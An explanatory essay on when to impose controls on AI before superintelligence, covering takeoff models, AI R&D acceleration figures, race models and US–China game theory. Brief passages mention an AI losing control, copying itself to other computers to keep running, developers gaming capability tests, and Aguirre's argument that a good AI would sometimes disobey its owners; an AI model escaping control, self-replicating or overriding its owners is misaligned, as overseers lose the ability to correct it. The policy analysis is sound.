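# Governing superintelligence after AGI: when to impose controls, and whether the great powers would cooperate

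## What AGI and superintelligence are, and the question of when to impose controls

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or whole organisations of them, in nearly every intellectual field. Researchers disagree about how soon either will arrive, but many expect AGI within a few years and think superintelligence could follow soon after.

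Governments and companies therefore have to decide when to put firm limits on the technology. Some people expect or recommend light constraints until AI reaches human level, and strict controls only then, before superintelligence. Others think strict controls will come too late if they start only at AGI. A limit in one country may achieve little if its rivals carry on, so the debate over timing also involves whether rival states, above all the United States and China, would agree to stop short of superintelligence.

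### Competing definitions

The term "human-level" is vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) pointed out in *Keep the Future Human*. He preferred to define AGI as the combination of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). A system with only one or two of these properties is not AGI. A chess program, for example, is highly competent but narrow, and a chatbot may be general but need constant oversight. Aguirre's full AGI has all three at or above the level of top humans, which is a higher standard than matching skilled ones. He compared superintelligence with institutions rather than individuals, describing systems that could replace companies, nations or a whole civilisation.

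The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses more specific milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defined an Automated Coder as AI that the leading company would keep for coding even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used two more. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group treats this last milestone as a step on the way to superintelligence, but it is very close to some definitions of superintelligence itself. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Newsweek that the word means intelligence that "surpasses the best human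 minds across virtually every field" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

Uneven abilities make the boundary even harder to find. For example, by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the codebase of Anthropic, its developer, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Claude was weaker at choosing what to try next in research. Anthropic compared its choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

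Under a strict test, AI would count as AGI only when its weakest important ability reached human level. By then its strongest abilities would be far above that level, so AGI and an early form of superintelligence might arrive almost together. Under a looser test, AI would count as AGI sooner, perhaps while it still failed at things any competent employee can do. No test is generally accepted, which is a problem for any rule like "stop at AGI", because the people enforcing it would first have to agree that AGI had arrived.

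American official usage has added another source of confusion. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Giella found that some agencies were still using "AI" in early December. The United States and China also agreed to use the new term in their official dialogue on the technology (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An American document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. The dispute over when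 to impose controls is about superintelligence in the older, narrower sense.

### Recursive self-improvement and the crossover

If governments wait until AGI to impose firm controls, they have to agree on and enforce them in the interval between AGI and superintelligence. That interval may be short, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors and each generation speeds up the next. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet reached recursive self-improvement but could do so before most institutions were ready, as Nolan reported. According to the technology site The Decoder, only the supply of computing power limits the pace in the fullest version of their scenario.

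The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book that year, set out the stages in *Superintelligence 6*. Machine intelligence first passes human level. It later reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, after which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than the work of people outside it does. Then a single system matches the capability of all human civilisation, and finally it reaches "strong superintelligence". Bostrom called the transition a slow takeoff if it takes decades or centuries, a moderate one if it takes months or years, and a fast one if it takes minutes to days.

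Which of these happens depends, in his model, on a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At the crossover, the system takes over from people as the main source of this effort, and from then on optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence. If it rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows only linearly, with no explosion. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends largely on whether improvements get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

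Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably hold steady or fall around human level. An AI that could read fast might absorb everything on the internet, and its owners could buy more hardware to run it on. AI would also attract much more money and talent once it reached human level. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, without ruling out a slow one.

Grace did not think the argument held. She objected in particular to the assumption that either progress just before the crossover would already be explosive or the crossover would lie close to human level. As a counterexample, she imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next round of improvements comes 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback is far too weak to cause a takeoff. A participant in the discussion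 under *Superintelligence 6* objected to the other half of the argument, saying that developers would surely use cheap hardware and the contents of the internet on the way to human level, so these reserves would not still be untapped when AI reached it. Events have supported that objection, since developers trained today's models on much of the internet and spend enormous sums on chips. The Google example is less convincing now, because AI contributes far more to AI research than a search engine ever contributed to Google.

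### An illustration of the time available

As an illustration, suppose that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take N years at the pace of human researchers, and that AI multiplies that pace by f. The transition would then take N/f years. Five years of work would take six months at ten times the human pace, which falls within Bostrom's moderate case. It would take two and a half years at twice the pace and about five weeks at fifty times.

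In practice f would not stay constant. If the first half of those five years of work went at five times the human pace and the second half at twenty times, the first half would take six months and the second six weeks. Most of the time to react would come early, when the acceleration is least obvious.

The multiplier f measures how fast AI capabilities improve overall, which is easy to confuse with how much faster each researcher works. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, showed how large the difference can be. Cotra argues that capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of computing power. Faster researchers improve only the algorithms. If the two sources contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its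 old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. If algorithms contribute more than half, the speedup they need is a little smaller, and Cotra's own range is two to three times.

Improving algorithms also takes experiments, which need computing power. Cotra assumed that research labour and experiment computing matter about equally (a Cobb–Douglas function), so that output rises with the square root of labour when computing stays fixed. Two to three times the progress in algorithms then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimated that doubling overall progress at Anthropic in late 2026 required researchers to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at around twelve times.

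If "ten times the pace" in the illustration describes the researchers, f is only about two, and five years of work takes two and a half years instead of six months. Even that estimate assumes a value for N, which nobody knows. The calculation also leaves out power supplies, chip factories, and any experiment outside a computer that can't be sped up.

However, better AI raises f again. Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *AI 2027* also depicted one year between full automation of coding and superintelligence (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Some economic models also compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study. A range of several months to a few years seems fair, with real weight on both sides. The lower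 end is less time than most legislatures take to pass a major law.

### How near AGI is in late 2026

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. The share had been less than 1% in February, and the speed of this increase matters more than the level it reached.

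To assess the effect on results, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's performance data, staffing and computing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which real work often lacks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

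Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's findings that AI alone raises the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. By a rough calculation, AI then accounts for 0.7/1.7, or about 40%, of current progress at Anthropic. That would put the company slightly short of Bostrom's crossover.

The same forecasters moved their dates earlier as a result. On 10 November 2026 they wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that the first milestone would arrive before 2029. Their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to the acceleration that METR's figures imply.

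These forecasts deserve weight, but they change a lot. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was running at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. By November, the group judged that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of that scenario. The METR report was the largest influence on the new dates, so any error in it would affect them too. A government that planned its controls around a forecast date for AGI would have had to redo the plan within a single autumn.

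### A prediction and a recommendation

People who say that firm regulation will come at AGI may be predicting that governments will regulate AI lightly until it reaches human level, or recommending that governments wait until then. Bostrom, for instance, argued in 2026 for reaching AGI quickly and pausing there. That is a recommendation, and it could be sound even if governments impose firm regulation earlier.

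It is also possible to believe the prediction and reject the recommendation. Aguirre wanted governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI and to stop before AGI, but he thought the political will to do so was missing. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development before a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, beginning with the industry and leading to an international agreement. Someone who shares their view but doubts that governments will act has reason to expect failure, but that doubt is not an argument for waiting.

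The two claims also need different evidence. Laws, treaties and the behaviour of companies are evidence for or against the prediction, and one strict, enforced limit on development before AGI would be strong evidence against it. The recommendation depends on whether the benefits of faster progress up to human level outweigh the risk of getting there without the means to stop. It also requires that someone recognise AGI when it comes, that the transition to superintelligence last long enough for a response, and that the leading developers and their governments be able and willing to halt.

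Governments can also decide on a control before they need to apply it. A government can pass a law today whose limits take effect only when AI reaches a measured capability, and states can negotiate inspections years before they need them. Agreeing on such a trigger in advance would spare them from negotiating everything during the six months in the illustration. They would still have to choose which capability should trigger the limits. A trigger at human level leaves much less room for a late or mistaken measurement than one that takes effect while people still do most of the research.

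## 2013 to 2024: a model of the race and the first proposals to pause

Developers who all fear a catastrophe may still rush towards one if each would rather take the risk than let a rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a small mathematical model of this problem nearly ten years before the first widely signed call for a pause.

### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

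A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, teams usually differ a lot in capability, and cutting precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to 0, the team that takes the most risk wins, and every team ends up taking almost no precautions.

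Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = es, so the team gains εes/µ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

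s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level just below s − Δ. It has no reason to do this if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), its expected payoff if the leader wins. The leader can therefore choose s = Δ/e, up to 1, without being overtaken.

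### A two-team example

In a two-team example with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9.

- If neither knows any capability, both choose s = 1.5/2 = 0.75. A wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.
- If each knows only its own, A chooses 1.2/2 = 0.6 and B chooses 0.45. A wins by 0.6 to 0.45, with a 40% chance of disaster.
- If both capabilities are public, A can afford only as much safety as its lead, 0.3. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

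A wins every time, and B's only effect is to make A's victory more dangerous. With a wider gap, such as capabilities of 1.4 and 0.2, a leader who knew the gap could take full precautions and still win. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, with µ still at 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
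| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, for instance, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

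Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is always safest on average when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. In 2013 they thought this described AI research fairly well, because teams knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores for each new model, which is closer to the public case, where every team's capability is known. That case is most dangerous when the leaders are close together and hostile. This complicates agreements, since inspectors who check on a rival may reveal how close it is. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that secrecy also makes trust harder to build. They preferred to reduce enmity through shared technology and common aims, and to encourage teams to merge.

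The model leaves out too much for its percentages to be forecasts. It assumes that complete precautions always work, but if nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI safe, even a team with no rivals faces a disaster. It has one race with one winner, so nobody learns from a small accident or waits for better safety methods. All teams are equally hostile to their rivals, and none would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The model also has no governments to hold the teams to an agreement. It does show why developers who are neither reckless nor stupid might cut corners, and why a promise to be careful does little if it doesn't change the incentives.

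### What superintelligence would require of policy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) wrote about governments in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should shift people's existing priorities, whatever those were, without arguing for one moral theory or political programme. They called this a "vector field" approach because a vector field gives a direction of movement from every starting point.

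Some of their requirements concerned the size of the gains and the danger of losing them. They wanted a high probability of safe superintelligence, soon enough for people now alive to benefit, since it might lead to medicine that stops ageing. They also wanted safety techniques that caused little delay or loss of performance. Finally, they wanted "conditional stabilization", meaning that someone could step in if a failure to coordinate would otherwise end in catastrophe, perhaps through intensive global surveillance or a single world authority.

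Bostrom and colleagues argued that everyone exposed to the risk from AI should get part of the benefit, including a village girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it. If a state became so rich that it could end poverty abroad with 0.1% of its income, the most important thing would be that it gave something, and whether it gave 1% or 10% would matter much less. They also wanted to avoid sudden concentrations of wealth and power, and to protect digital minds from mistreatment if they could suffer. They wanted to control how fast such minds multiplied, because unlimited copying could push incomes down to subsistence and let the copies dominate elections.

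Their requirements for the process of government bear most directly on timing. Because the transition to superintelligence could outpace any treaty negotiation, Bostrom and colleagues wanted governments to be able to make and enforce global decisions very quickly or, failing that, to slow AI down to a pace that ordinary decision-making could match. They did not say when governments should slow it down, or how much delay a given gain in safety was worth to people who might die waiting. The second question became a central one in 2026.

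### The open letter and OpenAI's agency

Many people who feared that a machine would seize control of the world had hoped to build a safer one first. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, December 2022) argued that people should at least consider not building such machines while it was unclear how dangerous they would be.

Three months later, the idea reached the newspapers. On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key developers. If developers didn't agree quickly, governments should impose one. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce,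 so that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit growth in the computing power they used. The Future of Life Institute quoted this and replied that the time had come. It cited human cloning and changes to the human germline as technologies that society had already held back from.

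More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but the pause didn't happen. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the letter made governments take AI more seriously, but companies kept speeding up development and investing heavily in infrastructure. The letter gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", and six months was very little time to write safety rules, set up auditors and win the agreement of every important developer.

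In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, OpenAI thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. It proposed that the leading projects coordinate their work, and said the world would probably need an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests, and the authority could restrict how widely a developer deployed its system. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes the central passage.

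The letter would have stopped the next generation of models, whereas the authority OpenAI proposed would have regulated them only if they crossed a threshold, which OpenAI didn't specify. This suited OpenAI, which was about to build those models. A threshold has no effect until states agree on a number and give someone the power to inspect. OpenAI said that the authority would be needed "eventually" but set no date for starting work on it. OpenAI also doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence altogether. The Decoder reported its view that this would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

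### Now, at a trigger or at the last moment

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted an online debate about pausing AI. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised it the following month. All the participants considered AI dangerous, and they broadly agreed on what a working pause would involve. Governments would ban models that took more computing power to train than GPT-4, track high-performance chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not join the pause. The participants disagreed about whether a pause could succeed, whether it would do more good than harm, and when it should begin and end.

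The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs, so the pause might not have delayed anything.

Some wanted to stop as soon as possible and for much longer. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with David Manheim that large training runs had to pause and that the response could not wait. Both wanted a multilateral agreement among countries and international companies. Manheim also wanted a regulator, like the one for medicines, that would approve small systems quickly and examine the most advanced ones for dangerous abilities. Bensinger went further and defended a total stop.

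A conditional pause would begin only when AI reached a measured level of danger. A regulator might, for example, test whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there. If the model completed 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop improving it until there was good evidence that it couldn't do harm this way. Supporters expected this plan to attract more people than an immediate ban, because few would object to the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system. Companies wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing, and safety researchers would have more capable models to study when the pause came. Supporters also thought the political will to stop would grow as evidence of danger accumulated.

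The trigger may come too late if a test misses the dangerous ability or a developer games the test. Supporters proposed setting it well below the point of real danger. Those who wanted to start immediately also objected that even a narrow nuclear treaty between two countries can take three or four years to negotiate, and that climate agreements have taken longer. A low trigger doesn't fully answer this objection, so a conditional pause still needs most of the same early work as an immediate one. This problem came up again in the 2026 argument over whether to wait until AI reaches human level.

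A third group wanted to delay the pause until it would improve safety the most, which Astral Codex Ten called a "surgical" pause. If safety researchers learn most from advanced models, the best time for a six-month pause is just before AI becomes dangerous. How long the pause can last depends on the leader's advantage. A country or company two years ahead of less careful rivals could pause alone, without a treaty, for almost two years and still finish first. The leader in the race model likewise trades its gap Δ for safety, and can gain very little safety from a narrow lead.

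The calculation requires the leader to know both how close AI is to becoming dangerous and how far behind its rivals are. A developer that expects two more years of harmless progress when only one remains will pause too late. One that overestimates its lead will either lose it or end the pause in a panic. Astral Codex Ten reported that supporters advised making both estimates very conservative, which means pausing earlier and for a shorter time than the theory suggests. The surgical pause then looks much like a conditional pause with a low trigger, except that the leader decides when to start. A formal trigger seems better than the leader's own judgement, because the leader has the most to gain from building one more model.

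### Aguirre's case for not building AGI

All these plans allowed for AGI eventually or left the matter open. In November 2023, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) argued against building it at all under anything like present conditions. Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted to limit AI indefinitely to a level close to GPT-4, before it became better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual work.

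He argued that developers would probably lose control of such systems even if they solved some of the technical problems. Researchers didn't know how to make a powerful AI care about what people want. Even if they learned how, a system that reliably did good would sometimes have to disobey its owners, because people sometimes ask for harmful things. If the system were obedient instead, companies and armies would hand over more and more decisions to it, under pressure from competitors doing the same, until they could no longer take those decisions back. If one country did keep a perfectly obedient superintelligence under control, its rivals would see it as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it.

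Aguirre concluded that competition and human control could not both last. A single group might take over, or rivals might agree to hold the technology jointly, but he saw no institution that could be trusted with that technology. He thought an attempt to take over would more likely lead to war than succeed.

Aguirre thought that people would give up surprisingly little by stopping. Narrow systems were already superhuman at tasks such as predicting protein shapes, and developers could combine them with general models no stronger than GPT-4, in arrangements that humans could inspect. He expected this to bring most of the medical and scientific benefits, though more slowly. If some benefits did require superhuman AI, humanity could still build it later, once it was safe, but nobody could undo a release that went wrong. He acknowledged that people would die because of the delay if superhuman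 AI would have cured diseases sooner, but he still considered the delay justified.

His plan relied on computing power, which regulators can count more easily than intelligence. GPT-4 had taken roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Very few companies make the necessary chips and machinery, so governments could enforce a cap through them. Aguirre proposed four steps:

1. The US government asks companies to stop training runs above the cap.
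2. Within about a year, developers register every run above one-hundredth of the cap. Large clusters of chips need regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep running.
3. The United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips set up a United Nations agency with similar oversight.
4. The members agree on binding limits, and the agency can refuse permission to any system that exceeds them.

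According to *Keep the Future Human*, the United States required registration only above 10^26 operations, under an executive order it later rescinded. International caps remained proposals, although the draft treaties of 2025 took up the idea.

Aguirre acknowledged that the cap would weaken over time. As chips improve, it applies to smaller and smaller clusters, and as algorithms improve, the same computation produces a more capable model. In image recognition, for instance, the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, a run of 10^25 operations in late 2026 would achieve what took about 1.6 × 10^26 in late 2023, and the cap would have to fall every year just to keep capability from rising. He also admitted that many permitted systems, working together, might amount to the superhuman AI he wanted to prevent.

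In 2023 he wrote that no AI system could reliably carry out formal reasoning over many steps. Developers have since overcome that limit, which supports his prediction that the remaining gaps would close. But it also means that AI is now well beyond the level at which he wanted to stop. A government adopting his plan today would have to freeze AI at a much higher level or take away systems that people already use.

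### Objections to an early pause

The main technical objection to stopping early is that spare computing power builds up. Chips get cheaper during a pause, and researchers can keep finding better algorithms with small models. When the pause ends, developers use all of this at once, and AI jumps suddenly instead of passing through several intermediate models. People would lose the chance to find faults in each of these models before the next arrived.

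Aguirre cites figures that can be used to estimate the size of the jump. If the cost of computation falls by 30% a year and better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor of 2.5 a year, a fixed budget buys about 3.6 times as much effective computing power each year. A six-month pause would then lead to a jump of less than twofold, and a two-year pause to one of about thirteenfold. Aguirre considered the tenfold difference between models trained with 1 and 10 × 10^24 operations significant, so the jump after a two-year pause would matter, while the one after six months probably wouldn't.

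Regulators could avoid the jump by raising the cap in small steps, or reduce it by limiting the production of chips as well as their use. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, thought politics would make this difficult, because countries outside the agreement would catch up and pressure to lift the limits quickly would grow. Supporters of a conditional pause hoped to avoid much of the problem by stopping later, when they expected AI progress to be slower. So far, that expectation has been wrong. With AI now speeding up AI research, a pause in 2026 or 2027 would have to hold back faster improvements than one in 2023, unless it also covered research on algorithms.

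Belrose also argued that a pause would favour the least careful developers. If the United States stops for a year and China doesn't, an American lead of 18 months shrinks to six. Within a country, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to comply. Others might rent chips abroad, move their researchers, or design models that fall outside the legal definition. These are strong arguments against a voluntary or purely national pause, but the letter had asked for a pause that was verifiable and included every key developer. Export controls on chips would slow down countries that refused to join, and a leader can pause alone and stay ahead if the pause is shorter than its lead. The controls might not hold for long, since a country shut out of the chip trade has a strong incentive to make its own chips.

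Aguirre made the more basic reply that if nobody can control superintelligence, the first country to build it wins nothing, so its rivals have no victory to fear. This argument changes the race only if both governments believe it. A government that thinks it can control the technology will still see a pause as a chance for its rival to catch up.

Another objection, from Belrose, was that safety researchers needed advanced models to work on, and that theorising before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Another participant, Daniel Filan, replied that Bostrom's early work had got some things right and had even anticipated the direction of later research. Belrose's argument is stronger where experiments are concerned, but it counts mainly against a very early pause. It doesn't show that researchers need each new model as soon as companies can build it, since they could spend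 years studying the ones they have.

Writers also disagreed about whether a pause would ever end. Matthew Barnett noted that the temporary halt to nuclear tests above ground had become permanent, and that regulators had made new nuclear power stations almost impossible to build for decades. He argued that governments might extend an AI pause indefinitely because nobody could prove an advanced AI safe, and that they would then need ever more intrusive policing to enforce it as training became cheaper. Manheim doubted that countries would keep a policy in place after everyone agreed that it had become irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten described permanent stagnation as a greater worry than world dictatorship. It put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, and the chance of extinction or social collapse within a century without AI at over 50%. Those numbers are guesses. The blog still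 argued that short, well-designed pauses could make AI much safer.

Manheim thought after the debate that the two sides differed much more in their predictions than in their values. People who expected AI to be easy to control opposed a pause, and many who expected it to be hard said they would change their minds about a particular system given good evidence that it was safe.

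## 2025: whether rival powers would agree to stop short of superintelligence

The 2023 debate was mostly about what companies should do. By 2025 more of it was about states, because if either the United States or China gave up superintelligence alone, the other could still build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written in 2024 that an international treaty on AI safety seemed "fanciful" to him. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, quotes this as the usual answer to why nobody shuts down AI development. Whether he was right depends heavily on how dangerous the two governments think superintelligence is.

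### A game for two states

Suppose two equally capable states can each race to superintelligence or hold back. Each state scores 100 if it alone controls a superintelligence, 0 if only its rival does, and 60 if neither builds one. If the first superintelligence escapes control, which happens with probability p, both states score −100. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

A state that races alone then expects a score of 100 − 200p. If both race, each expects 50 − 150p. A state that holds back while its rival races expects −100p. The scores are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with p.

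| A state's expected score | p = 0 | p = 5% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 50 | 42.5 | 5 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | −5 | −30 |

If both governments think superintelligence is controllable, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. At a 5% risk, racing gives a payoff of 90 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 42.5 instead of −5 if the rival races. So both race and end up worse off than if both had held back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's pessimism fits this case well.

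At a 30% risk, a state whose rival holds back gets 60 by also holding back and only 40 by racing. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither side gains by breaking it. But a mutual race is also stable, because a state whose rival races gets 5 by racing too and −30 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint becomes stable at p = 20%, where racing alone is worth exactly 60.

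Both governments have to believe in the danger for either to hold back. If one puts the risk at 30% and the other at 5%, the less worried one races regardless, and the more worried one does best to race too. Even when both put the risk at 22%, each should hold back only if it is at least 91% sure that the other will. At a 30% risk it needs to be 64% sure, and at 50% only 29%.

The 20% threshold depends on the scores. It would fall to 10% if the governments valued a world without superintelligence at 80, and rise to 40% if they thought losing control was no worse than losing the race.

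Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out a fuller version in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They fixed the risk from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, and asked how bad a loss of control would have to be for a pause to be worthwhile. By their formulas, a mutual pause between two equal states in a winner-takes-all race is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That threshold drops to 0.8 if the loser keeps 30% of the winner's benefit, and by about as much if the states are less certain what it takes to build superintelligence. A state would pause while an equal rival raced only if losing control were nearly nine times as bad as winning is good.

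*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also found that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. None of these models can show what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argued that fear of losing control was rising, and cited open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and new government safety institutes. They also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, but the United States has since rescinded it, which suggests that governments can also become less worried.

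### Whether a deal is easier before AGI

Waiting for AGI would give governments better evidence of the danger. It would also give the leader more to lose.

If inspectors could catch any cheating at once, the only choice would be between both states racing and both holding back. A leading state with a 60% chance of winning the race would then gain from a deal if there were any risk of losing control. With a 75% chance, it would want the deal only if it put that risk at 9% or more, and with a 90% chance, only at 16% or more. A country that has AGI when its rival doesn't might well put its chance of winning that high.

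A late deal is therefore easier only if evidence of danger grows faster than the leader's confidence in winning. A serious accident could have that effect. But the first AGI might instead behave well for months, and the leader would then see less reason to stop while growing more confident that it would win.

However, a halt at AGI would let both countries keep the income and medicine that human-level AI produced, which an earlier halt would forgo. If this raised the value of holding back from 60 to 70, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would accept a deal once the risk reached about 11%, rather than 16%. Evenly matched rivals would still accept an early deal at a lower risk than that.

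In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is more reluctant to pause than the leader. A leader with a 90% chance of winning will always pause if its rival does, but the laggard will join only if losing control is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. This is because "pausing" in the model means taking full precautions, after which one side still builds superintelligence, so a leader that pauses with its rival keeps its lead and probably wins later. If the two sides instead agree to build no superintelligence for decades, the leader gives up the benefits of winning and becomes harder to persuade than the laggard. Anyone proposing a pause has to say which kind they mean, because that determines which government will object.

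Researchers also disagree about whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous time before AGI or from the race itself. Perry World House collected papers on this question in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied to such proposals in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that the reasons for a race to superintelligence were also reasons against it. They asked what would follow from the racers' own assumptions, which were that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understood this and acted to survive. They didn't estimate how likely a loss of control was.

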